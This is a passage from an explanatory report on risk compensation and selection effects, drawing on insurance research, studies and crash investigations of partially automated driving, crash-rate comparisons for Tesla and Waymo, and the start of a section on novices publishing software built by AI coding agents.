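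The reviewed studies agree more on when people adapt their behavior. Several found that drivers offset more of the safety benefit of equipment that prevents accidents, such as antilock brakes, than of equipment that makes accidents less harmful, such as airbags. One likely reason is that drivers notice better brakes every time they slow down.

### What insurance records can hide

Insurance economists have the same problem separating selection from behaviour. They call the behavioural part *moral hazard*, which means taking less care because an insurer bears some of the loss. A standard test checks whether, among people an insurer offers the same terms, those who bought more cover make more claims. If they do, the cause could be adverse selection, moral hazard or both.

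Two opposite effects can cancel out and leave no link between cover and claims. Suppose drivers who choose basic cover make 10 claims per 100 drivers a year, while those who choose full cover are more cautious and would make 8 if they had basic cover. Full cover makes the cautious drivers less careful, and their claims rise by a quarter, to 10. The insurer sees the same rate in both groups, even though there is both advantageous selection and moral hazard. The same effects could be cancelling out when a deployer finds that users of an AI assistant make as many serious mistakes as non-users.

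People in this example differ only in how risky they were to begin with, but they can also differ in how much they expect to change their behavior. In a 2013 study of health insurance, Liran Einav and co-authors described how some people buy generous cover because they plan to use more medical care once it costs them less. They called this *selection on moral hazard*. Winston and colleagues' model of airbags includes the same behavior, since a driver may buy an airbag because it allows them to drive faster.

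This fits AI assistants closely, because people often use them to do things they could not do before. Suppose a company gives 100 randomly chosen homeowners free access to an assistant that explains electrical work, and 10 of them rewire something they would otherwise have left to an electrician. The company then starts charging, and those 10 subscribe, along with 10 people who always did their own wiring. If the company applied the trial's 10% rate to its 20 subscribers, it would expect only 2 of them to use the assistant for work they would otherwise have left to an electrician, when 10 of them do.

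Past records would not have identified them, because they had never touched the wiring and so had no electrical accidents. This kind of selection can therefore be strong even when people who adopt an assistant have better records than those who don't.

It can also happen when everybody has access, because people decide for each task whether to use the assistant. A solicitor may write routine letters herself and use the assistant only for an area of law she has never practised. The tasks she gives the assistant are then harder for her than her usual work, even though the mix of users has not changed.

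### Drivers who did not respond to their insurance

Selection on moral hazard requires people to anticipate how protection will change their behaviour, and there is good evidence that they often don't think about this even while driving. *Re-examining Moral Hazard under Inattention* (Jin, 2023) used phone sensors to detect when a ride-hailing company's drivers held their phones in a moving car, across more than 10 million trips. Holding the phone for an extra 2.3 metres per mile was associated with a 1% higher accident rate, after allowing for differences between drivers, places and times.

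The company's drivers could not choose their own insurance cover. When changes in state rules reduced that cover, phone use did not detectably change. Drivers also did not cut their phone use much in rain or snow, when holding a phone was considerably more dangerous. This is strong evidence against a simple theory that people constantly adjust their risks. It is also better evidence than insurance claims, because many accidents never lead to a claim.

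Jin then sent one text message to a random group of drivers who were heavy phone users. Their phone use fell by a third on the first day and was still 15% lower after a month. The message was more than a reminder, because it also mentioned that passengers' complaints about unsafe driving could lead to suspension. But phone use also fell a lot when drivers were on their way to a pickup, with no passenger in the car to complain.

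The result limits the case for risk compensation but doesn't refute it. The cut affected only part of the drivers' cover, such as payments for their own medical costs, and few people think about their insurance policy when their phone buzzes. On trips with passengers, the message had more effect in rain and snow and among drivers who stood to lose more from a suspension, so drivers did respond to risk once something had drawn their attention to it. An AI assistant's help is much harder to overlook than an insurance policy.

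## What do drivers do differently when the car is helping to drive?

Drivers easily notice partial automation, so it should change their behaviour more than insurance did. Researchers have filmed drivers' hands, tracked their eyes and logged their speeds, and have mostly found complacency, in which drivers make the same trip but watch the road less. Some evidence suggests that drivers also take more risk on the same trip by going faster. Evidence about trips that people would not otherwise have made is scarce, and comes mainly from interviews, such as Hardman's with Tesla owners, and from videos.

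### What the driver still has to do

Partial automation combines two systems. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver sets and slows for slower traffic, and lane centring steers the car. Adaptive cruise control alone is Level 1 on the industry's scale, and the two together are Level 2. The driver must still watch the road, spot hazards and take over whenever the automation fails.

The automation can fail in ways that a driver would not guess. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one example in BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. On the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the system's cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle when the car is above 65 mph. Ford chose this because distant signs and bridges can look like stopped cars to the sensors, and braking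 hard for no reason is also dangerous.

The car also has automatic emergency braking, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect that system to react to a stopped car at high speed in the dark. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the 65 mph limit. Someone could drive for thousands of miles behind moving traffic, see the car brake correctly every time, and reasonably conclude that it would brake for a stopped car too.

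### Watching the road less

The most detailed evidence comes from a trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) studied 29 Boston-area drivers who each borrowed a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that drivers could use whenever they liked but that required them to keep their hands on the wheel. Analysts reviewed video of about 139 hours of motorway driving and noted when drivers were handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming or reaching for things.

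Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of driving time each group spent on these distractions.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, driving manually | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, driving manually | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
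| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B did fewer distracting things with Pilot Assist than without it, but by weeks 3 and 4 the pattern had reversed. From the first two weeks alone, researchers might have concluded that the system made people more careful. Group B's odds of distraction with Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4 were 4.4 times as high as in the first two weeks. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) Group A's were 3.3 times as high, though the range of uncertainty just includes no change. Group A also took both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist, up from 0.5%, while group B almost never did.

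In the first two weeks, Group C's odds of distraction were already 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it, and those odds changed little after that.

These numbers are less reliable than they look because Groups A and B hardly used Pilot Assist in the last two weeks. Group B's odds of eating, grooming and similar activities rose almost 24-fold, but that figure is based on about nine minutes of activity in 36 minutes of driving, and a few long meals could account for it.

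Group C provides much more data. In weeks 3 and 4, the raw percentages imply that its drivers' odds of distraction were 2.2 times as high with Pilot Assist as without it. The statistical model, which allows for repeated observations of the same driver, gives 1.3 times, a result consistent with no difference. The model's estimate may be lower because the more distractible drivers did much of the driving with Pilot Assist, in which case some of the raw difference reflects selection rather than a change in behaviour.

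Drivers also chose when to switch the automation on. If they did so on quiet stretches, when they would have felt freer to pick up a phone anyway, the comparison exaggerates the automation's effect. The same problem arises with the solicitor who decides which jobs to give her assistant.

Group C's software, driving and training could each explain why it differed from the start. These drivers had the newest software, which kept steering in more places, and they did more than twice as much motorway driving as either of the other groups. Their training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups' training had emphasised its limits. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), favours the motorway driving as an explanation, since these drivers spent more time where the system works well. The training seems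 at least as plausible, because people adapt to what they believe a system can do, but the trial cannot separate the two effects.

Although the study was published in 2025, the driving took place between 2016 and 2019. Pilot Assist checked only whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, whereas many newer systems also use a camera to check the driver's eyes.

Reagan and colleagues point out that looking at a phone should be safer when the car is holding its lane, so more distraction does not necessarily mean more danger. But if the automation halved the danger of each distracted minute, doubling the number of distracted minutes would cancel that gain, and group C's distracted time did roughly double at first.

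### Longer glances at the screen

Newer and much larger data come from Germany. In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) analysed 10,139 bursts of touchscreen use in more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars between October 2021 and January 2022. A camera behind the steering wheel tracked where drivers looked.

The average glance at the screen was 12% longer with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 20% longer when the car was steering too. Earlier research links glances of more than two seconds to crashes. At 70 mph, a car travels about 200 feet in two seconds. The odds that a burst of screen use included a glance of more than two seconds were 2.7 times as high with cruise control as in manual driving, and 3.6 times as high with both systems. For a burst of screen use on a typical trip, the statistical model implies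 that the chance of such a glance rose from about 28% in manual driving to about 59% with both systems.

Drivers still paid some attention to conditions. In manual driving, they kept their glances shorter at higher speeds and on bends. On bends taken at more than 100 km/h, they looked at the screen for 47% longer when the car was steering than when it was controlling only the speed. They seem to have relaxed most where the car had taken over the hardest part of the driving, as we would expect if people respond to the particular help they get.

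The drivers were Mercedes-Benz employees with special licences for prototypes, so they knew the cars unusually well. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't tell one driver from another. Part of the difference could therefore come from employees who tended both to use automation and to take long looks at the screen. The data also start only when a driver touches the screen, so they show how drivers used it but not how often they reached for it. And if drivers used the screen for longer at a time when the car was helping, they had more chances to take a long glance during each use.

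Other studies are mostly consistent with this. Ebel and colleagues cite an American study in which partial automation led to longer and more frequent glances away from the road, but no significant change in their average length. Reagan and colleagues discuss a study by McDonnell's team in which, after six weeks of practice, drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it. Perhaps some drivers take supervising seriously and find it tiring.

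As far as anyone can tell, all of this behavior is complacency. Reagan and colleagues recruited commuters, and many of the Mercedes-Benz employees were driving for work. Nothing suggests that they made these trips because the car could steer.

### Driving faster

Speeding is a different kind of adaptation, because it makes the driving itself more dangerous. Monfort, Reagan and colleagues (2022), in *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, lent 40 Boston drivers either a Volvo S90 or a Range Rover Evoque for about four weeks. In free-flowing traffic, the drivers' chance of speeding was 77% when they drove manually and 95% when they used adaptive cruise control. Adding lane centring raised it only to 96%.

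The drivers also went slightly further over the limit. According to IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), the difference was a little more than 1 mph in zones with a 55 mph limit. IIHS used a common formula to estimate that this would raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. The estimate is based on the change in speed rather than on crashes in the study, and it leaves out everything else the system does.

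Drivers might go faster because they feel safer, which would be risk compensation, but the design of cruise control may also explain it. Drivers have to choose a set speed, and both cars let them change it in 5 mph steps with a button. A driver who sets 60 in a 55 mph zone is speeding all the time, while the same driver in manual control would drift above and below the limit. This driver has not deliberately traded added safety for speed, although the result on the road is much the same.

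Adaptive cruise control has benefits that could outweigh the extra speed. Reagan and colleagues cite field research in which drivers who used it kept longer gaps and braked more gently. But IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation reduces crashes overall.

The speeding study and the Pilot Assist trial should not count as fully independent evidence. Both used data from the same MIT programme and the same model of Volvo, so some drivers may appear in both.

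### What regular users think the car can do

IIHS also surveyed about 600 regular users of partial automation, about 200 for each of three systems (*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). All three systems require the driver to supervise. But 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving, as did 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

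Names and advertising may explain some of this gap. Cadillac's commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song, and "Autopilot" suggests an aeroplane. Super Cruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which the other two do not. But the owners also differed in sex and age. Most Cadillac and Tesla owners in the survey were men, and Tesla owners tended to be younger, while the Nissan owners were about equally men and women. The survey can't show whether the systems produced these attitudes or attracted people who already had them.

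Drivers can also feel comfortable looking away without actually doing so. But users of all three systems said they were more likely to eat or text with the automation on. About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, which both systems do when a driver keeps ignoring warnings. Some of them had confused this with a brief interruption, so the true share is lower. The survey left out people who had tried the automation and stopped using it, who may well have been more cautious.

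### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

The NTSB's report of March 2026 covers two crashes in early 2024, both at night and both involving a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode.

On 24 February, a man was driving home from San Antonio to Houston, following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. His car was going 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane, and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of him had seen it and changed lanes.

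Neither the driver nor the car braked before the crash. The car had warned him twice in the preceding half-minute to look at the road. In the last five seconds he looked mainly at the screen, and his final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It also blamed the failure of Ford's systems to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the road. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

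Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was driving at 72.4 mph through a work zone in Philadelphia where the speed limit was 45. Her car hit a Hyundai whose driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Prius. The Hyundai and Prius drivers both died. The NTSB estimated the woman's blood alcohol at 0.14–0.19 grams per decilitre; the legal limit is 0.08. A blood test also found cannabis, and an image from inside the car showed her holding what looked like a phone.

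The NTSB gave the probable cause of this crash as the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction caused by her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speed also contributed, since at 45 mph she would have had the stopped Hyundai in view for nearly 8 seconds instead of about 5. Ford's design contributed too, because BlueCruise could hold the speed she was driving in a work zone.

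The NTSB criticised other parts of the design. Drivers could use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, although neither of these drivers had done so. A feature that ties the car's speed to the posted limit was optional, and drivers could set it to go 20 mph over that limit. The driver-monitoring system rated both drivers as attentive in the last five seconds. The government had set no performance standards for systems like these, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had missed a 2024 deadline to require technology in new cars to prevent impaired driving.

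In the San Antonio crash, the automation probably changed how closely the driver watched the road. He was going home anyway, and he was less than 5 mph over the limit. The crash seems to have resulted from complacency combined with a limitation that the manual did not explain.

The Philadelphia crash is harder to classify. According to the car's data, it was doing 77 mph before the driver engaged BlueCruise, and it had been in hands-free mode for only 86 seconds when it crashed. So BlueCruise did not start the speeding, although it kept the car at an illegal speed. Nobody established whether she would have driven home drunk in an ordinary car. Many people do, and 12,429 people died in American crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver in 2023.

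The NTSB interviewed neither of these drivers, so it inferred their overreliance from where they looked, what they were doing and which warnings they had received. The inference is reasonable, particularly for the San Antonio crash, where the driver knew the car well. But people also use phones and screens in cars without automation, and we can't tell from two crashes how much less these drivers would have used them without BlueCruise.

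Neither driver had a recorded moving violation, so both would have qualified for BlueCruise even if a carmaker had offered it only to people with clean driving records.

### Drivers asleep in Teslas

In 2026, NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of a moving Tesla, 17 of them from that year (Shepardson, 2026, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, Reuters). NBC also found 13 cases of fines for dangerous use of Tesla's driver-assistance system, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (Darth Sahara, 2026, *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом*). By late November, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) had described dozens of instances in the United States and Canada, though most of these may be the same cases.

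Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transport secretary about the videos on 9 September. He wanted NHTSA to make sure that carmakers prevent foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that is predictable from ordinary human behaviour, and that nobody encourages drivers to rely on these systems to a dangerous degree. He set a deadline of 30 September for answers to five questions, according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*. Tesla says its systems need active supervision and do not make the car autonomous.

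The concern about encouragement is not far-fetched, given the in-car messages that proposed Full Self-Driving to drowsy drivers.

But drivers who look the same on video may have been doing different things. One may have set off wide awake and dozed off because there was little to do, which is an extreme form of complacency. Another may have felt tired at the start and driven only because the car could steer, which makes the whole trip a new use. Some may not have been asleep at all, like the nurse who said her eyes were open.

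The videos also can't show how often this happens. If one in every 100 such drives ends up in a published video, 43 videos would mean 4,300 drives. If one in 100,000 does, they would mean 4.3 million. A rise in videos from one year to the next could reflect more sleeping drivers, more Teslas on the road, or more people looking out for sleeping drivers. Fines depend on where the police are and what they notice. Even fatal crashes can escape attention for a while. Ford learned about the one in San Antonio two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum.

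Videos of sleeping drivers also don't allow a fair comparison with ordinary cars. A driver who falls asleep without automation usually leaves the lane within seconds, so there is little time to film it. Such drivers appear in crash statistics instead, if at all. Videos will therefore show sleeping drivers mainly in cars that can steer themselves, even if people fall asleep just as often in other cars.

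The largest gap in the evidence is whether a tired or drunk person would have driven without the automation, which a video or an arrest report rarely shows. Carmakers could learn more by giving a random group of owners free access to the automation and checking whether they drive late at night more often than other owners.

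## Who chooses driving assistance, and do crashes fall overall?

Carmakers unintentionally ran a rough version of such a trial by adding driver assistance to some versions of a car years before others. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) uses these differences to estimate whether crashes fall after accounting for who buys the cars and how they then drive. It covers automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control, lane-departure warnings and blind-spot systems. Most of these only warn the driver or step in during an emergency, so we can learn little from the results about partial automation.

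### How the Texas study works

The researchers combined records of every vehicle registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 with police crash reports. Unlike Levitt and Porter, they had data on cars that never crashed, so they could estimate how many crashes the features prevented.

The researchers used each car's identification number to work out its trim (the version of a model, such as basic or luxury). On the Acura MDX, for example, the top trim had assistance from model year 2015 and the middle trim from 2018, while the basic trim never had it in this period. People who pay for the top trim may be more careful than other buyers, but that was presumably also true in 2014, when no MDX had assistance. They could therefore compare the change in the top trim with the change in the basic trim.

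Here is how that works, with invented numbers for accidents per 1,000 cars in a single calendar year.

| | 2014 model | 2015 model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic trim (never has assistance) | 50 | 48 |
| Top trim (has assistance from 2015) | 40 | 33 |

The top trim had 14% fewer accidents in 2015 than we would expect without assistance. Its accident figure was 40 in 2014, and a 4% fall like the basic trim's would have brought it to 38.4, but it fell to 33. Comparing the two trims in 2015 alone would credit assistance with a 31% cut, which is too high because the top trim already had 20% fewer accidents than the basic trim in 2014.

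Across thousands of combinations of model, year and trim, Maheshri and colleagues found that driving assistance reduced single-vehicle accidents by 14% and multi-vehicle accidents by 11%. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. The best estimate of the change in fatal multi-vehicle accidents was close to zero, but the data are consistent with anything from a 22% fall to a 28% rise.

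The researchers knew whether a trim offered assistance, but not whether buyers paid for it where it was optional or left it switched on. If some drivers didn't buy the features or turned them off, the features do more for the people who use them than these figures suggest.

Using odometer readings from the 14 largest counties, the researchers found no detectable change in how far people drove. Their estimate rules out a fall in mileage of more than 4%, so a large drop in driving does not explain the fall in accidents. It does not rule out a rise of about 12%, but the researchers counted accidents per type of car rather than per mile, so their results already include any accidents from extra driving.

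The statewide effect was small because about 85% of vehicles still had no assistance available at the end of the period. The researchers estimate that assistance cut Texas road deaths by about 1.9%. Total deaths rose by 19.5% anyway, largely because Texans drove about 20% more miles.

### Did assistance change who bought these cars?

The method gives the wrong result if assistance changed who bought the top trim. Suppose careful people switched from the basic trim to the top one in 2015 to get emergency braking. The top trim would look safer and the basic trim more dangerous, and the researchers would credit both changes to the braking. If the people who switched were those who text at the wheel, the study would understate the benefit.

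Maheshri and colleagues note that higher trims also come with features such as leather seats, so assistance is only one reason to buy them. The share of buyers choosing higher trims did not rise when assistance arrived. The researchers also bought data on more than 200,000 owners from a marketing company. Once a trim had assistance, its buyers were slightly more likely to be male, married and educated, and were more interested in new technology. Nearly all of these changes were smaller than 5%. The exception was the share of Black buyers, which changed by nearly 20%. The researchers did not think this change reflected attitudes to safety.

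Crash records from before people bought assistance show that households that bought it early had crashed about as often as those that bought it later. Households that never bought it crashed somewhat more often than those that did. The researchers attribute this to the missing features, but it could also reflect mild advantageous selection.

Selection could explain the whole result only if the mix of buyers had changed a lot. Suppose careless drivers crash twice as often as careful ones, and half of a trim's buyers are careful. Selection alone would cut accidents by 14% only if the careful share rose from 50% to 71%. That seems unlikely because the buyers' measured characteristics hardly changed, although those characteristics predicted crashes poorly.

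These checks do not rule out every other explanation. The benefit grew in later model years, perhaps because the technology improved or drivers learned to use it, but safety-minded people may also have switched to these trims as word spread. Records of past crashes cannot identify people who bought assistance because they planned to drive differently. And if a trim got better headlights in the same year as emergency braking, the measured benefit of the braking would include the effect of the headlights. Selection could therefore account for some of the fall in accidents, but probably not most of it.

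Choice will matter less because American rules require automatic emergency braking on all new cars by autumn 2029. Drivers who get it without choosing it may respond differently from those who chose it, as reluctant seat-belt wearers did in Janssen's Dutch experiment.

### Did drivers give back any of the safety?

Maheshri and colleagues did not measure how people drove. They argue that they didn't need to, because any change in driving already affects the number of accidents. If the features would prevent 20% of accidents with no change in behaviour, and bolder driving offset 6 of those 20 percentage points, they would find a 14% fall. They would find the same fall if the features prevented 14% of accidents and nobody drove differently. A regulator can use the result in either case, but it doesn't show that drivers failed to adapt. It is evidence against the theory that drivers completely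 offset every safety improvement.

The researchers add that the benefit was similar across speeds, weather and times of day, and take this as a sign that drivers did not systematically change their behaviour. The similarity is weak evidence for that, because a driver who starts texting more may do so in all conditions.

Cars with and without assistance also crash into each other. A car that brakes automatically protects the older car in front, so the comparison group gets some of the benefit and the study underestimates the effect. This bias is probably small, because few cars had the features and nearly half of the fatal accidents involved only one vehicle. But bolder drivers could endanger people in other cars, and the estimate for fatal multi-vehicle accidents is too uncertain to rule that out.

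Two of the three researchers, Winston and Maheshri, concluded in their 2006 study that drivers offset the benefit of airbags and antilock brakes. The Texas study has far more data, but it also covers different devices. Emergency braking may not activate for months, so drivers are less likely to notice it than better brakes.

### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims also suggest that these features work. In *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's partner organisation, compared claims for Mazdas with and without assistance. Its data cover 11.3 million vehicle-years (one vehicle-year is one car insured for a year). Each row of the table adds a feature to those above it.

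| Features | Claims for damage to other people's property | Claims for damage to the driver's own car |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with collision warning | −13% | −3% |
| Plus adaptive cruise control, lane-departure warning and automatic high beams | −16% | −4% |
| Plus steering to prevent lane departures | −19% | −5% |
| Plus pedestrian detection | −30% | −16% |
| Plus an alert for tired or inattentive drivers | −23% | −13% |
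| Plus automatic braking in reverse | −39% | −17% |

The gain at each step can't be credited to the added feature alone. The larger packages came on newer cars, with better versions of the older features, and few recent Mazdas lacked assistance altogether. The 16% figure could therefore be anything from 7% to 25%. Adding the alert for tired drivers brought no further gain, perhaps because it works only after about 20 minutes at 41–86 mph.

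HLDI adjusted for drivers' age, sex, marital status and location, but it could not measure how carefully they drove. Cars with a heads-up display, which projects information such as speed onto the windscreen, had 3–9% fewer claims, depending on the type of claim. The display may help drivers keep their eyes on the road, but people who pay extra for one may also be safer drivers. The same could be true of people who pay for other features.

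The average claim for damage to the driver's own car was usually higher with assistance, because sensors are expensive to replace and the features mostly prevent minor crashes, leaving the costlier ones. Anyone who looked only at the average claim could mistake this increase for worse driving.

A larger study of newer cars also found clear benefits. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) matched about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020–24 to more than 700,000 crashes. GM (2026), which supplied the equipment records, reports that rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 57% and crashes in which a car left the road fell by 15%. The rear-end figure is much larger than the Texas estimates partly because it counts only the kind of crash that emergency braking is meant to prevent.

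### Is partial automation different?

The evidence that partial automation prevents crashes is much weaker. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) studied crashes of Nissan Rogues in 17 states. On motorways, Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues without it. Rogues that also had ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, had 62% fewer, which looks like an extra benefit from the automation.

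Cicchino then checked roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use the system. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 26% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues with only emergency braking, and 43% fewer on the slow roads. The system was mostly off on the slow roads, so it could not have caused the difference there, and something else about the cars or their owners probably did. For lane-departure crashes, the gap was largest in the dark, and IIHS notes that Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights.

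This check is useful but not conclusive, because Cicchino knew how far people drove but not on which roads. If owners of ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they drove there less.

In BMWs, partial automation did not significantly reduce lane-departure crashes beyond the reduction from lane-departure prevention. HLDI at first credited ProPILOT Assist with preventing crashes, but its 2021 analysis found no benefit beyond that of emergency braking.

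Lennox, Scully and colleagues are more optimistic in *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology*, where they say that every published crash study of partial automation points to lower risk. The Rogues also had lower crash rates, but Cicchino's check suggests that automation was not the main reason. The cars she studied are old, though, and newer systems may do better.

Owners also differ greatly in how much they use these systems. According to research that Cicchino cites, the hands-free system Super Cruise had never been used in 28% of the GM cars equipped with it. A study of all owners could therefore miss a large effect, good or bad, on the few who rely on the automation.

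Even a perfect system might not reduce total crashes. According to Cicchino, interstate motorways account for 26% of American miles but only 10% of crashes, and partial automation on those roads could prevent only 6% of all crashes. Suppose a group of typical drivers has 100 crashes a year, and a perfect system prevents 6 of them. If each driver had been driving 12,000 miles a year and now drives another 4,888 on motorways, as Hardman and colleagues estimated for Tesla owners with Autopilot, the extra miles add about 6 crashes even with the system in use, bringing the total back to about 100.

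### Why crashes per mile can mislead

Carmakers often compare crashes per mile with their system on and off. Suppose a system has no effect on safety, and everyone has 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 3 elsewhere. Suppose also that people drive 90% of their miles with the system on motorways, but only 40% of their miles without it. They will have 1.2 crashes per million miles with the system and 2.2 without it. The rate is 45% lower with the system only because more of those miles are on motorways.

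Where people use driving assistance can account for much of its apparent safety benefit. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2021) reanalysed a carmaker's claim that crash rates were 43% lower with more automation. Adjusting for how much of the driving was on motorways reduced the difference to 10%. Adjusting for drivers' ages would also raise the carmaker's reported crash rates by 11%.

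Comparing new cars with the average car adds another distortion. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) examines Tesla's report that cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) on highways had one major collision per 8.9 million miles, compared with one per 1.5 million for the average American car, which is more than 12 years old. Teslas driven manually with modern safety features went about 5 million miles between major collisions. Using those Teslas as the baseline reduces FSD's advantage from 5.9 times to about 1.8 times.

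Tesla calls the comparison with its own manually driven cars the most direct and statistically valid one. It removes most of the difference in car age, but drivers still decide when to use FSD. Koopman gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes FSD switch off and also makes manual driving more dangerous. He concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be either safer or more dangerous. Stan (2026), citing a Reuters review, reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that these figures nevertheless reached regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

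The mix of people using the system can also change over time. Stinson (2026), in *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors*, says that FSD appeals to older people who don't want to rely entirely on their own abilities, though nobody has counted how many of its 1.74 million subscribers are older. In HLDI's Mazda data, drivers aged 70 and over made 16.5% more claims for damage to their own cars than drivers in their thirties. If more older drivers subscribe, FSD's crash rate could rise even while each of them becomes safer.

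A change in the kind of driving can have the same effect. According to the analyst's blog post *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), the share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. If major collisions are three times as common per mile off highways as on them, this change alone would raise their overall rate by about 7%.

### Driverless taxis and impaired riders

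Passengers in a driverless taxi don't need to be sober or awake, so attracting drunk and exhausted people could be one of its main benefits. The woman who crashed in Philadelphia while using BlueCruise would not have endangered anyone as a passenger in one.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers counted only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. The reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, except in Austin, where Waymo's rate was 4% higher but the sample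 was small.

Road type also matters. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, built separate benchmarks of human crash rates for freeways and surface streets.

But Waymo's overall effect on crashes also depends on who rides and what they would otherwise have done, and crash rates per mile measure neither. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Researchers could use these dates much as Maheshri and colleagues used trim levels, checking whether drunk-driving crashes fell in each city after the service arrived, compared with cities that did not yet have it.

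The invented figures for the tired nurse were 10 crashes per 100,000 trips when she drove herself and 1 in an ordinary taxi. If a driverless taxi crashes 68% less often than an ordinary one, its rate is about 0.3. Every 100,000 driverless trips would then prevent about 9.7 crashes if they replaced tired driving and 0.7 if they replaced ordinary taxi rides, but would add 0.3 if the riders would otherwise have stayed where they were. One trip that replaces tired driving therefore offsets the added risk from about 30 trips that would not otherwise have happened, before counting the miles that the taxis drive empty.

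## Do coding assistants lead novices to build software they could not check?

Coding assistants let people who can't program get software by describing what they want. A novice who publishes that software is usually responsible for its security, but may have no way to tell whether it is secure. A passenger in a driverless taxi, by contrast, doesn't need to know how to drive, because the taxi company takes care of the driving.

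### How someone who can't program publishes an application

Vibe coding means making software by describing it in ordinary language and letting an AI agent write the code. For example, the manager of a small clinic might ask for a website where patients book appointments and staff read patients' notes. The agent chooses the technology, writes the files, installs any outside code it needs and runs the website. The manager tries the site, tells the agent what is wrong, and repeats this until it works. Platforms such as Lovable and Replit can then put the site online.

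Coding agents can build the first version of an application very quickly. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), two agents built 400 web applications, and the typical one took about three minutes. By early 2026, Lovable was reporting more than 8 million users and over 100,000 new applications a day, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026).

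Before letting patients use the clinic's website, an experienced developer would check that the server refuses when a patient asks for someone else's notes, since hiding the link on the screen is not enough. The developer would also check that the code sent to visitors' browsers contains no secrets, such as the database password. They would make sure a backup exists where the agent can't delete it, and would try restoring it. If patients pay online, the server should set the price and confirm that the money has arrived, because a dishonest customer can alter anything in their own browser.

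The manager could click through every page and find nothing wrong, because all of these faults are compatible with a website that works.

### Are people making things they would not have made before?

The clearest evidence of new uses comes from people who can program. Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with its assistant, Claude, would not have been done without it. Examples included nice-to-have dashboards and exploratory work that would have cost too much to do by hand. They used Claude in about 60% of their work, so the new tasks made up roughly a sixth of everything they did.

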